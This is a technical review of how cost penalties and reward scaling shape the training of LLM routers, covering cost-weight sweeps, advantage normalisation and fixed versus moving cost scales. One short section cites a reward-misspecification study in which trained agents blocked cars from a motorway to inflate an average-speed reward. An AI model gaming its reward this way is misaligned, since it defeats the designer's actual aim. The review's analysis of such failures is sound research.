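If every model's price halves, the square root of each call's cost falls by about 29%. Both percentiles fall by the same proportion once the buffer has refreshed, so the scaled costs return to exactly what they were before. If the prices halved during training, calls would look cheap until the new prices had replaced the old ones in the buffer. The call at 10 would fall to about 7.1, and its reward would rise from 0.2 to 0.49, then return to 0.2 after about 16 updates.

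An operator who loses a fixed sum on each failure should use expensive models more often when all prices fall together, because each extra right answer costs less. A router retrained at the new prices with the same alpha would not learn to do this, and a tenfold rise in all prices would not make it use expensive models less often. Only changes in one model's price relative to another's affect what it learns.

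This insensitivity lets the designer express costs in dollars, euros or rough price tiers and get the same reward. Models that the router never calls also don't affect the scale. In LLM Bandit, by contrast, adding an expensive model that nobody would use can change the choice between two others.

### The case for a moving scale

A designer who sets a scale before training may get it badly wrong, since a router's average cost can differ by a factor of almost 30 depending on what it learns. Router-R1 can also accept new models, whose prices and answer lengths the designer may not know in advance. On a scale suited to expensive calls, savings among cheap calls barely change the reward. With percentiles fixed at 2 and 12, moving from a call at 3.5 to one at 2.5 halves the money spent but adds only 0.1 to the cost reward. That saving may matter a great deal to a service that handles millions of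 simple queries, and a moving scale makes it count for more in the reward.

These are good reasons to measure the range of costs, but not all of them require the scale to keep moving. A designer could record the percentiles during a short trial run and then freeze them. This would keep most of the protection against outliers and give each value of alpha a constant meaning. However, if the router later became much cheaper than in the trial, the penalty would distinguish less between cheap calls.

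### What experiments have tested

Router-R1 compares values of alpha, but not window sizes, percentiles or a fixed scale. Its first author, Haozhen Zhang, has since used the same scaling in two systems that manage an AI agent's memory, without testing the window separately in either.

The nearest test comes from BudgetMem, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Aware Budget-Tier Routing for Runtime Agent Memory*, describe. BudgetMem extracts useful information from past conversations in five processing steps, and its router chooses a low-, middle- or high-cost version of each. The program adds up the costs of all the steps before taking the square root, so spending on any step can raise the penalty until the total reaches the 95th percentile. It also multiplies the cost reward by an alignment factor:

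alignment factor = standard deviation of task rewards ÷ standard deviation of cost rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The alignment factor is meant to stop the reward that varies more from dominating the updates. In one experiment, the low, middle and high versions used language models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers removed the alignment factor but kept the percentile scaling, with a cost weight of 0.3. The router then used the low-cost version for most steps, and answer quality fell to the lowest level in the comparison. With the factor, the router used a mixture of versions, and quality changed more smoothly with cost.

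So scaling cost to between 0 and 1 does not by itself stop it from dominating the task reward. The experiment is less informative about why, because the alignment factor also changes the effective cost weight. If cost rewards varied twice as much as task rewards, the factor would cut the weight from 0.3 to 0.15. A lower cost weight without the factor might have prevented the collapse just as well.

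The factor also would not stop the exchange rate from drifting. Once the buffer has refreshed, cost rewards spread over most of the range from 0 to 1 whether the percentiles are 2 and 12 or 2 and 4, so their standard deviation, and therefore the factor, is similar in both cases. The factor would even add a new source of drift. If task rewards are either 1 or 0, their standard deviation falls from 0.5 when half of the answers are right to 0.3 when 90% are right, so the cost penalty would weaken by 40% as the router improved.

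*HiVe-Mem* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same window, percentiles and alignment factor to a program that decides which stored text and images to show a model. It counts tokens without multiplying by a price. The experiments removed parts of the memory system one at a time but did not change the scaling.

Some training methods rescale rewards a second time, which can shift the balance between quality and cost again. GRPO does this within each group of attempts, and *ReCal* adjusts the advantages for each part of the reward and each dataset.

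### Scales that stay fixed

Several other routers use a cost scale that does not depend on the router's behaviour. *OrcaRouter* uses a fixed budget per call. If the operator set it at 10 cents, the default weights would make each cent cost 0.04 of reward, so a right answer would be worth 25 cents throughout training. Halving prices would halve the penalty. The risk is a badly chosen budget. If most calls cost a tenth of a cent, a 10-cent budget makes the typical penalty 0.004, and training barely rewards the router for saving money.

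The designer can instead set the scale using a development set, a sample of tasks kept for tuning. *RCR-Router* (2025) describes a system that decides how much shared context each of several cooperating AI agents receives, and its reward scales token use and delay by statistics from such a set. This keeps the cost and quality terms comparable in size and prevents the router's own choices from moving the scale, but the sample has to resemble the training tasks.

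Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, use a logarithm:

scaled cost = log(1 + cost) ÷ log(1 + highest cost in the dataset)

Logarithmic scaling is meant to reduce the instability that large cost differences between models can cause. If the highest cost is 999 units, calls that cost 9, 99 and 999 units have scaled costs of one-third, two-thirds and 1, so each of these roughly tenfold increases adds the same amount. The scale depends on the highest cost alone, but the logarithm softens the effect. If the highest cost were 9,999 units, the scaled cost of the 9-unit call would fall from 0.33 to 0.25, whereas on a proportional scale it would fall to about a tenth of its former value.

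Unlike percentile scaling, this formula gives different results in different units of money. Suppose one call costs $0.0001 and the highest cost is $0.01. In dollars, the call's scaled cost is 0.01. The scale is close to proportional here because the logarithm of 1 plus a very small number is almost the number itself. In thousandths of a cent, the scaled cost is 0.35. The formula also requires knowing the highest cost in advance. Tsai and Tran could look it up because they used RouterBench, a dataset that records what each of 11 models cost on every query. They did not test the logarithm against other scales.

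A scale can also adapt more slowly. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes a router that chooses which reward model, a program that scores answers, should judge each pair of answers during training. The router's rewards may drift in size, so the method rescales them using the 20th and 80th percentiles of all past rewards, not just recent ones. If Router-R1 kept its whole cost history, a few hundred cheap calls late in training would hardly move the percentiles. The exchange rate would be steadier, but costs from Router-R1's first, nearly random choices would influence it until the end of training.

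Reinforcement learning systems used percentile scaling before Router-R1. DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning system that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its returns, which are totals of expected future reward. It divides returns by this range, but never by less than 1, so it shrinks large returns without magnifying small ones. DreamerV3 scales the whole return, so the balance between parts of the reward stays the same. Router-R1 scales only the cost, so every change in the range changes how much accuracy a given saving is worth.

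A similar lower bound would limit this drift in Router-R1. If the divisor could not fall below 5 in square-root units, the rewards for the calls at 2.5 and 3.5 would differ by 0.2 after the shift to cheap models, instead of by 0.5. The most expensive calls would still all receive a reward of 0, but the cutoff would be a square root of 7 instead of 4, so the reward would distinguish a mid-priced call at 4 from an expensive one at 10.

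## Experiments that vary the strength of the cost penalty

The most direct way to test a cost penalty is to train the same router several times, changing only the cost weight. In Router-R1, accuracy barely changed up to a cost weight (alpha) of 0.6, then fell by 12 points between 0.6 and 0.7. Routers trained with weights just above that drop were, on average, less accurate and more expensive than a fixed rule of always calling the largest model. Results for other routers range from similar losses to large savings with no measurable loss of quality.

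### Router-R1 at five cost weights

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter router at alphas of 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with the same pool of six models each time. They tested each version on 500 questions from each of four datasets. Questions in Natural Questions and PopQA mostly require a single fact, while those in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining several. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets and includes some alternatives tested on the same datasets. Cost is the raw cost of calls to the pool, so it is zero for a model that makes no calls.

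| Router or rule | Exact match | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Router-R1, alpha 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
| Router-R1, alpha 0.6 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
| Router-R1, alpha 0.7 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| Router-R1, alpha 0.8 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| Router-R1, alpha 0.9 | 22.9% | 5.7 |
| Always call the largest model | 30.1% | 19.5 |
| Untrained 3B model picks a model | 29.3% | 19.5 |
| RouterDC (trained by another method) | 25.6% | 45.6 |
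| Fine-tuned 3B model, no calls | 20.7% | 0 |

Raising alpha from 0 to 0.6 cut the cost by 14% and left average accuracy unchanged. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 cut the cost by 77% and average accuracy by 12 points. The loss was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell from 42.2% to 23.6%, and smallest on Natural Questions, where it fell from 38.8% to 31.8%. Little changed between 0.7 and 0.8. The last increase, from 0.8 to 0.9, cut the cost by another 78% and average accuracy by another 3 points.

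Many operators would gladly give up some of the accuracy at the top of the table to save money. The router without a penalty gets 9 more questions in 100 right than the largest-model rule, but it costs about seven times as much. Each of those extra right answers costs about 1,300 units, compared with about 65 units per right answer under the rule. The routers with penalties of 0.7 and 0.8, however, were on average less accurate than the rule and still cost at least 30% more.

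How the two routers compare with the rule varies by dataset. On Natural Questions, both were about two points more accurate than the rule but cost more. On PopQA, they were slightly cheaper but 7 to 8 points less accurate. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they were less accurate and cost more. Even the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, answering directly without any calls and so at no cost, got 26.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. That is more than any of the three routers with the highest alphas, although the routers at 0.7 and 0.8 cost 31 units per question there. Some of the untrained model's correct answers may be guesses, since many questions in that dataset offer two candidate answers, such as which of two films came out first.

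### How much of the drop the penalty explains

The penalty can explain why a router has lower accuracy, but not why it does worse than the largest-model rule on both accuracy and cost. Router-R1 could have learned that rule, since its format allows a single call followed by an answer. The rule would probably have earned a higher reward than the routers at 0.7 and 0.8 at any alpha, though the square root and clipping in the cost formula mean this is not certain. Training therefore seems to have missed a policy with a higher reward.

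The router trained at an alpha of 0.6 may also have missed a behaviour that would have earned more reward, in this case a cheaper one. Its accuracy was about 12 points higher than that of the router at 0.7, which at an alpha of 0.6 is worth 0.4 × 0.117, or about 0.047 of reward. Switching to the cheaper router's behaviour would have increased the total reward if it raised the cost reward, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than about 0.08. The rise would probably have been much larger, since that behaviour cuts raw cost by more than three-quarters. If so, the reward already favoured the cheaper behaviour at 0.6, but training did not find it. The drop would then mark where training happened to reach that behaviour, and a second set of runs might put it at a different alpha.

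Zhang and colleagues read the results more favourably. They describe the decline in accuracy as gradual, recommend an alpha of 0.6 as a good balance, and conclude that alpha gives designers a controllable trade-off. The recommendation is reasonable for someone who wants high accuracy, because 0.6 costs less than 0 and loses no accuracy on average. The claim of control is weaker, because none of the five settings would suit a designer who wanted to spend about 60 units per question. The results do not show whether an alpha of 0.65 would cost about that much or stay close to the cost on one side of the drop.

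They also report that training with the penalty led the router to call a small model first and a larger one only if necessary. In one published transcript, the question is where the father of the Inca ruler Topa Inca Yupanqui died. The router calls Llama-3.1-8B, which replies that it has no specific information, and then Llama-3.1-70B, which gives the right answer, Cusco. In the transcripts from the router trained without a penalty, every call goes to the 70-billion-parameter model.

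This is what a designer would hope for, but the paper gives only three transcripts with the penalty and does not report how often the pattern occurs or at which alpha. At an alpha of 0.9 it must be rare, because the average question costs less than a third of one call to the largest model. The pattern also depends on the small model responding that it cannot answer. Every model in the pool is instructed to do this and to recommend consulting others. When a small model gives a confident wrong answer, the router gets no such signal, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

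### How certain the Router-R1 results are

With 2,000 questions in all, the difference between two of the averages could shift by about 3 points either way by chance, depending on which questions were chosen. The 12-point drop is far larger than that. The router at 0.8 is also clearly less accurate than the largest-model rule, by 4 points, but the 3-point gap at 0.7 is borderline.

This margin does not include random variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues report one run for each alpha, and two runs with the same alpha can produce routers that differ in cost and accuracy. Still, a higher alpha probably did cause the drop. If luck alone had made two of the five routers expensive and accurate, there would be only a one in ten chance that they were the two with the lowest alphas. But there is too little evidence to tell at which alpha the drop would occur in another set of runs.

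*MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a different team, gives some indication of how much a router's scores ordinarily vary. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter router using the Router-R1 recipe. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the router got 24.2% right for $51.90, compared with 25.1% for $61.80 using GPT-5 alone. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, it scored 42.1 for $12.60, compared with 48.4 for $13.90. Over three runs, the router's scores had standard deviations of 2.2 and 3.6 points, respectively. A 12-point drop would be much larger than that variation. The comparison covers only one version of the router, so it can't show the effect of alpha.

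The cost figures in Router-R1's test leave out the router's own reasoning and the input to the called models. The largest-model rule also uses the 3-billion-parameter model to write the final answer, but it makes only one call, so there is less text to process and generate. Including the omitted costs would probably make the rule look even better.

Router-R1's best-known result, an average of 41.6% on seven datasets, comes from training with an alpha of 0, which means the router was not penalized for the cost of the models it called. The low costs at an alpha of 0.7 or above come from different routers that were much less accurate, so no single router achieved both results.

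### An earlier case of sudden change

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt described related abrupt drops in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained programs in simulated settings with rewards that measured the designer's aim imperfectly. As the programs became more capable, for instance through larger neural networks, performance on the real aim sometimes fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the aim was short journeys but the reward was for high average speed. Programs with large enough networks learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept the cars already on it moving fast.

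Pan and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the program's ability, while the Router-R1 test did the reverse. The losses also differ in kind, because nobody had agreed to hold cars on a slip road, whereas a cost penalty explicitly trades accuracy for lower cost. A linear reward can also switch suddenly between models even when that trade-off is set correctly. In both cases, an operator may see a good result at one setting and have no warning of a bad one at the next. In the Router-R1 test, accuracy held steady as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.6, so an operator would have had little reason to expect the 12-point loss at 0.7.

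### xRouter at three cost weights

Qian and colleagues tested xRouter, which has a gated reward, at lambda values of 1, 2 and 3, with up to three turns per task. The table shows its scores on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Lambda 1 | Lambda 2 | Lambda 3 | Change in cost from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.2% | 71.7% | 60.6% | −71% |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 50.0% | −44% |
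| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 67.7% | 42.3% | −10% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.8% | 78.4% | 80.6% | −13% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.02 | 7.98 | 8.32 | −14% |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 61.4 | +23% |

Raising the cost penalty from 2 to 3 made the router worse on science, mathematics and programming and better on the other three. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell 11 points and cost fell 71%, while on LiveCodeBench accuracy fell 25 points and cost fell only 10%. On LiveBench, the router with the heaviest penalty performed best but also cost the most.

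Qian and colleagues write that lambda 3 has the highest accuracy on LiveCodeBench, but in their table lambda 2 is highest and lambda 3 is lowest. The table is probably right, because they elsewhere describe lambda 2 as often more accurate than lambda 3, and the science and mathematics scores are also lower at lambda 3 than at lambda 2. If the text were right, the LiveCodeBench loss, one of the three large ones, would disappear.

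Chance could explain part of the other falls. AIME25 has 30 problems, so the fall from 76.7% to 50% is a difference of eight problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so its 11-point fall has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Like the Router-R1 paper, this one reports no repeat training runs.

Results changed much less on a second set of eight mathematics and programming benchmarks. Average accuracy was 71.4% at lambda 1, 72.6% at lambda 2 and 71.1% at lambda 3. Average cost fell by 15% from lambda 1 to lambda 2, then rose by 12% from lambda 2 to lambda 3. On five of the eight benchmarks, the lambda 3 router was both less accurate and more expensive than the lambda 2 router, despite its heavier cost penalty.

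### Why a heavier penalty did not always save money

Qian and colleagues suggest that extreme penalties make training unpredictable because the reward prioritises accuracy and the router may spend more to maintain it. Another possible explanation is that the gated reward does not penalise spending on failed attempts.

Another possibility is that the training method rescales rewards in a way that weakens the effect of raising lambda. GRPO and its relatives normally divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that query. Suppose a router answers a query correctly four times, twice at a cost of 0.1 and twice at 0.6. The cheap attempts earn 0.5 more than the expensive ones with a lambda of 1, and 1.5 more with a lambda of 3. After the division, the cheap attempts have an advantage of +1 and the expensive ones −1 in both cases, so lambda has no effect. It can matter only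 for queries on which some attempts succeed and others fail. If xRouter's training divides in this way, tripling lambda increases the pressure to save money by much less than a factor of three.

The sweep also lacks a router trained with a lambda of zero, so it is unknown how much accuracy the router would have gained without the penalty. Before training, the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on the eight benchmarks and cost more than any of the trained routers. Training with a penalty therefore raised accuracy and lowered cost.

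### xRouter against fixed choices

Qian and colleagues also used GPT-5-nano, one of the cheapest models in xRouter's pool, as a router without training it. On the eight mathematics and programming benchmarks, it usually answered the questions itself. Its average accuracy was 71.1%, the same as the lambda 3 router's, at less than half the cost. The lambda 2 router was 1.5 points more accurate than GPT-5-nano but cost 1.8 times as much.

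On GPQA Diamond, always using GPT-5-mini gave 76.8% accuracy at a slightly lower cost than the lambda 1 and lambda 2 routers, so it dominated both. The lambda 3 router was less accurate but compared better with the alternatives at its cost. Sending about a quarter of the questions to GPT-5-mini and the rest to the much cheaper GPT-OSS-20B would cost the same and get about 55% right, while the router got 61%. The heaviest of the three penalties therefore gave a reasonable trade-off between cost and accuracy on this benchmark, although the sample is too small to be sure.

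The LiveCodeBench comparison is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 alone scored 44.8%, higher than the lambda 3 router's 42.3%, and cost 8% less. All three routers scored far above GPT-5, which got 17.6% alone. Such a low score for one of the pool's strongest models suggests a problem with the test, such as answers that were cut off or wrongly formatted. The advantage of the lambda 1 and lambda 2 routers over single models may come partly from better-formatted answers.

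### A gentler exchange in RouteWeaver

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RouteWeaver*, found a much smoother trade-off. Two of the authors had also worked on Router-R1. Their router, which has 4 billion parameters, chooses among six models and also decides how to organise the calls. It can make one call, make several in sequence, or give different models roles such as planner and checker. The reward for low cost is

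cost reward = 1 ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

The reference cost is about 0.7 cents, the 95th percentile of costs early in training, and stays fixed after that. A right answer at this cost gets a reward of 0.5, and one at three times this cost gets 0.25. Wrong answers get nothing. Because the cost reward never falls to zero, a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however expensive the right answer is.

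| Alpha | Accuracy | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | none |
| 0.1 | 60.4% | −23% |
| 0.3 | 58.3% | −61% |
| 0.5 | 50.2% | −86% |

Accuracy falls much faster as the savings approach their maximum. It drops by 1 point over the first 23% of savings, about 2 points over the next 38%, and about 8 points over the last 25%. An operator could reasonably choose a penalty of 0.1 or 0.3, but would need a tight budget to justify 0.5. Model prices in this pool differ by at most a factor of eight, so the router at 0.5 probably saved money by making fewer calls as well as by choosing cheaper models.

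Several features could explain why accuracy held up better than in Router-R1. The cost scale is fixed, and wrong answers get no reward for low cost. The first 25 of the 90 updates reward only correctness, so the router learns to use its models before the penalty begins. Wang and colleagues also calculate separate advantages for correctness and cost, divide each by its own standard deviation, and combine them in proportions set by alpha. When all attempts at a query succeed, the push towards the cheaper attempts is therefore proportional to alpha. They did not remove these features one at a time in their cost experiments, and they did not test any alpha above 0.5.

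The test set had 1,060 questions. Chance could shift a difference between two versions by about 4 points either way, allowing for how the average weights five subject areas. The losses at penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 are within that margin, so these routers may be just as accurate as the version without a penalty, or a few points worse than they appear. The choice of questions can't explain the 11-point loss at 0.5. The costs exclude the router's own computation. The comparison includes ten other routers but no single fixed model, so it doesn't show whether always calling one of the mid-priced models would have beaten the router at 0.5.

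### Savings without a measurable loss

In one experiment, removing the penalty raised costs without improving results. *Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router called RIVET for tasks that take several turns. RIVET learns from records of past tasks to estimate the total future reward from choosing each model, and picks the model with the highest estimate. The reward subtracts a weighted cost at every turn and adds 1 if the task succeeds.

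With the default weight of 0.05, RIVET solved 87.9% of 141 test tasks, at a fifth of the cost of always using DeepSeek V4-Pro, which solved 84.4%. With a weight of zero, the cost was 3.2 times as high and accuracy was lower. With a weight of 0.5, ten times the default, the cost was 39% lower than at the default and accuracy was about 85%, a difference of four tasks. With only 141 tasks, none of these accuracy differences is reliable. The cost difference is much larger and suggests that, without a penalty, the router often chose stronger, more expensive models than the tasks required.

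A small penalty may help by breaking ties. When two models are equally likely to succeed, a router that considers only success chooses between them based on small errors in its estimates. Even a slight penalty makes it choose the cheaper model in these cases, without changing its choice when the stronger model is clearly better.

Other parts of RIVET's training affected accuracy more than the cost weight did. During training, RIVET uses the replies that models gave in past tasks. When Yan and colleagues withheld those replies and kept the penalty the same, the router solved 11 fewer tasks and cost 2.5 times as much. Without a safeguard against overestimating rarely tried models, the router cost more than twice as much and solved three fewer tasks. A router with a sensible cost weight can therefore still be expensive and inaccurate if it estimates models' performance poorly.

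A commercial example comes from the documentation of Experiential Labs' *coding-router* (2026), which chooses among ten combinations of model and effort setting for programming work. Its developer trained it on graded success minus weighted cost, and the finished router uses the same kind of formula when it chooses:

score = estimated chance of success − lambda × typical cost in dollars

Because the cost is in dollars, lambda sets the dollar value of a solved task. An early version used a lambda of 0.005, which makes a solved task worth $200, and the next version used 0.10, which makes it worth $10. The strongest option, Claude Opus 5 at high effort, typically costs $2.57 per task. At the higher lambda, that cost lowers its score by 0.26, so the router could choose a nearly free model that is 25 percentage points less likely to succeed.

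In the developer's tests, the later version cost between a quarter and a sixth as much as always using the strongest option. Its average grade on repository-level software tasks was 0.908, compared with 0.926 for the strongest option. On LiveCodeBench, the grades were 0.961 and 0.997. Experiential Labs calls this parity because the confidence intervals for the differences include zero, but the interval for LiveCodeBench also includes a loss of 10 points. Both got perfect grades on a third set, made up of short requests, so it was too easy to reveal a difference. The later version also draws on more past results than the earlier one, so the change in lambda may not account for all of the extra savings.

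### Learning to be cheap without a penalty

A router can also learn to prefer cheap models from its initial training examples. In *Route-and-Reason*, Shao, Liu and colleagues built R2-Reasoner, which splits a problem into subtasks and assigns each to one of nine models. To create training examples, a search program starts with an assignment based on the estimated difficulty of each subtask. If the final answer is right, the program tries cheaper models, and if it is wrong, it tries stronger ones. R2-Reasoner first learns to imitate the cheapest successful assignments from this search, and then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

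Although this reward ignores cost, the reinforcement learning stage did not make the system more expensive overall. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by an average of 3.5 points. Cost fell on four and rose on the other two, by 10% and 1%. The largest saving, 43%, was on a programming benchmark where accuracy rose from 33% to 38%.

One reason may be that a reward for correctness does not push a router away from a cheap model that already succeeds. If cheap and expensive assignments both lead to the right answer, they have the same advantage, so the router keeps the habit it learned from the examples. Router-R1 started without such examples, and without a penalty it settled on a large model. Shao and colleagues did not train a version with a cost penalty, so their results show that a penalty is not always necessary, but they do not show whether one would have done harm.

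### Reading a sweep of cost weights

Plots of cost against accuracy can hide failed runs. In *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy for each of a series of weights, ranging from cost only to quality only, but plotted only the policies that no other policy in the series dominated. Such a plot shows an operator the best available choices, but not how often training at a given weight produces a bad router, which matters to anyone who can do only one run. If Zhang and colleagues had done the same and counted the largest-model rule among the choices, the routers at 0.7 and 0.8 would not have appeared in the average results, and the rest would have looked like an orderly trade-off.

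The range of weights tested also limits the conclusions. Router-R1's sweep includes no weights between 0 and 0.6, where the reward may already favour cheap behaviour. Weights also cannot be compared directly between systems. An alpha of 0.5 in RouteWeaver is not equivalent to an alpha of 0.5 in Router-R1, because the two use different cost scales and reward formulas. Accuracy and cost in real money are easier to compare.

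After a sweep, researchers can calculate the reward each router would earn at every weight without further training. If the router trained at a given weight earns less at that weight than another router or a fixed rule, training failed to maximise the reward. If it earns the most but its accuracy is still unacceptable, the problem is the weight or the reward formula.

The Router-R1 averages allow a rough version of this check. Suppose the reward is accuracy minus weighted cost, where a cost of 1 is the average for the router trained without a penalty. The router trained with a cost penalty of 0.6 has the highest reward at weights from almost zero to about 0.12. From there to about 0.65, always calling the largest model is best, and above that, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, which makes no calls, is best. The router trained at 0.9 comes within about half a point of the best at its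 closest. The routers trained at 0.7 and 0.8 never have the highest reward, so no operator with this kind of preference would choose them, whatever weight they gave to cost.

The check and the averages behind it treat every question alike. They cannot show whether Router-R1 lost the 12 points on questions that only the most expensive model could answer or on questions that a slightly more expensive model would have got right.

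## What training runs show about instability and collapse

The reward formula determines which router would score highest, but how a router changes at each update also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO can cancel the cost weight on many queries, so a tiny penalty affects the update as much as a large one. Some training runs have also lost accuracy or stopped calling other models for reasons unrelated to price.

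### How GRPO can erase the cost weight

GRPO samples several attempts at the same query and calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a router makes four attempts under Router-R1's additive reward, all four answers are wrong, and the cost rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The reward for a wrong answer is just alpha times the cost reward. With an alpha of 0.1, the rewards are 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04. Their average is 0.065 and their standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With an alpha of 0.9, the rewards are 0.81, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.225, but the advantages are the same. An advantage is a reward's difference from the average divided by the standard deviation, and alpha multiplies both, so it cancels out.

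The same happens if all four answers are right. Each reward and the average rise by 1 − alpha, so the advantages stay at +1 and −1. Under xRouter's gated reward, lambda also cancels out when all four answers are right, but four wrong answers produce no update.

The cost weight does matter when some attempts succeed and others fail. The table shows the advantages under the additive reward for a group with one attempt of each kind.

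| Attempt | Advantage at alpha 0.1 | Advantage at alpha 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, cheap | +1.05 | +1.19 |
| Right, expensive | +0.94 | −0.76 |
| Wrong, cheap | −0.94 | +0.76 |
| Wrong, expensive | −1.05 | −1.19 |

Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome are common, though. If a router answers a query correctly 90% of the time, all four attempts succeed in 66% of groups. If it is right only 10% of the time, all four fail in the same share of groups.

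This can push a router away from the only model that can answer a hard query. Suppose the expensive model succeeds 20% of the time and the cheap one never does. Each group contains two attempts with each model, and alpha is only 0.01. The expensive model earns an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.01 for the cheap one. But in 64% of groups every attempt fails, and the expensive attempts get an advantage of −1. In another 32%, one expensive attempt succeeds, and the two expensive attempts average about +0.57. In the remaining 4%, both succeed and get +1. The expensive model's average advantage is therefore about −0.42, so the updates favour a model that is always wrong. The expensive model would have to succeed more than about 37% of the time for its average advantage to be positive.

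A gated reward prevents this error, because groups that fail entirely have no effect, but it allows the opposite error. If the expensive model always succeeds and the cheap one succeeds 80% of the time, all four attempts succeed in 64% of groups, and the expensive attempts get −1 in each of them. Their average across all groups is again about −0.42, even at a lambda close to zero. The gate therefore protects accuracy better on hard queries than on fairly easy ones.

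### Which routers this affects

Router-R1's default algorithm, PPO, does not divide by the spread of rewards within each query's group. Programs that rescale PPO's advantages usually do so over a whole batch of queries, so alpha still sets the balance between cost and correctness. The cancelling of alpha therefore probably does not explain why Router-R1's accuracy fell so sharply between alphas of 0.6 and 0.7.

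xRouter is more exposed, because DAPO inherits GRPO's division. DAPO normally adds a filter, which psrl's *DAPO*, a guide to one implementation, describes as dropping groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. With this filter, a router would learn about cost only from mixed groups, where lambda still matters. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, chose DAPO partly for this reason when they trained models to reason more briefly.

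The filter is optional, however, and nano-verl's *Recipe* lets the user filter groups by either accuracy or total reward. Four right answers with different costs have the same accuracy but different rewards, so a filter based on reward would keep them, and lambda would cancel out. Qian and colleagues do not state whether they used the filter. If they left it off or based it on reward, this could help explain why raising lambda from 2 to 3 did not reliably save money.

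xRouter's reward is also in some doubt. The paper gives the gated formula, but the model card that Qian and colleagues published with the trained router gives an additive one, quality minus weighted cost. Under the additive formula, groups of wrong answers would also push the router towards cheap models unless a filter removed them.

### Scaling each part of the reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose calculating a separate advantage for each part of the reward and then adding them up. When all four answers are wrong, the correctness part is the same for every attempt and contributes nothing. The cost part gives +1 and −1. Multiplying these by the cost weight, alpha, gives advantages of ±0.1 at an alpha of 0.1 and ±0.9 at an alpha of 0.9. A final rescaling over the whole batch keeps these proportions. Wang and colleagues used separate advantages of this kind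 to train RouteWeaver, the router with the gentler trade-off.

The method restores the cost weight, but it treats a trivial saving on one query like a large saving on another. For example, if four attempts call the same model and their costs differ by 1%, the cost part still gives advantages of about +1 and −1.

A simpler remedy would be to subtract the average without the division. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write calls to software tools. Over five runs, none of the model's test outputs had the required format, compared with 76% for GRPO and 81% for separate scaling. The division evidently helped the model learn the format, so removing it can cause a new problem.

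Their mathematics experiments are closer to the problem of cost, because they rewarded a model both for right answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and separate scaling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under separate scaling, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 updates. On AIME problems, the original model got 29.8% right, the GRPO version 23.1% and the separately scaled version 29.4%. Separate scaling also cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

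Even with separate scaling, the weights were not a reliable control. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight. The same could happen in a router, since always choosing a cheap model is much easier to learn than recognising which queries need an expensive one.

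Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate scaling, this gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the length weight also had more predictable effects. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long. These results suggest combining a gate with separate scaling when training a router, though a pass-or-fail length limit is simpler than a scale of prices.

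### ReCal's training runs

*ReCal* applies separate advantages to a router much like Router-R1, with the same six models, the same 3-billion-parameter starting model and training questions from the same two datasets. It uses GRPO with four attempts per question. The reward has five parts:

- the correctness of the answer
- the quality of the information that the called models return
- the output format
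- the number of calls
- a balance term that favours models the router has seldom used recently

The program applies its correctness threshold to the supporting rewards. It also weights questions more heavily when the attempts' rewards differ widely, keeping each question's weight between 0.8 and 1.25 times the normal amount. It then rescales the advantages for each dataset so that no single dataset dominates the updates.

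The table shows exact match averaged over seven datasets, with different parts of the method removed.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.1% |
| Without reweighting of questions and per-dataset scaling | 45.6% |
| Without separate advantages | 43.0% |
| Without separate advantages or the correctness threshold | 41.8% |
| Without any of these | 36.4% |

Separate advantages made the largest difference, about 5 points of accuracy. Removing the threshold as well lowered accuracy by only about 1 more point. The choice of test questions could shift these differences by 2 or 3 points, so the threshold's contribution is uncertain. The paper reports no repeat runs. The version without any of these features was less than 3 points more accurate than always calling the largest model.

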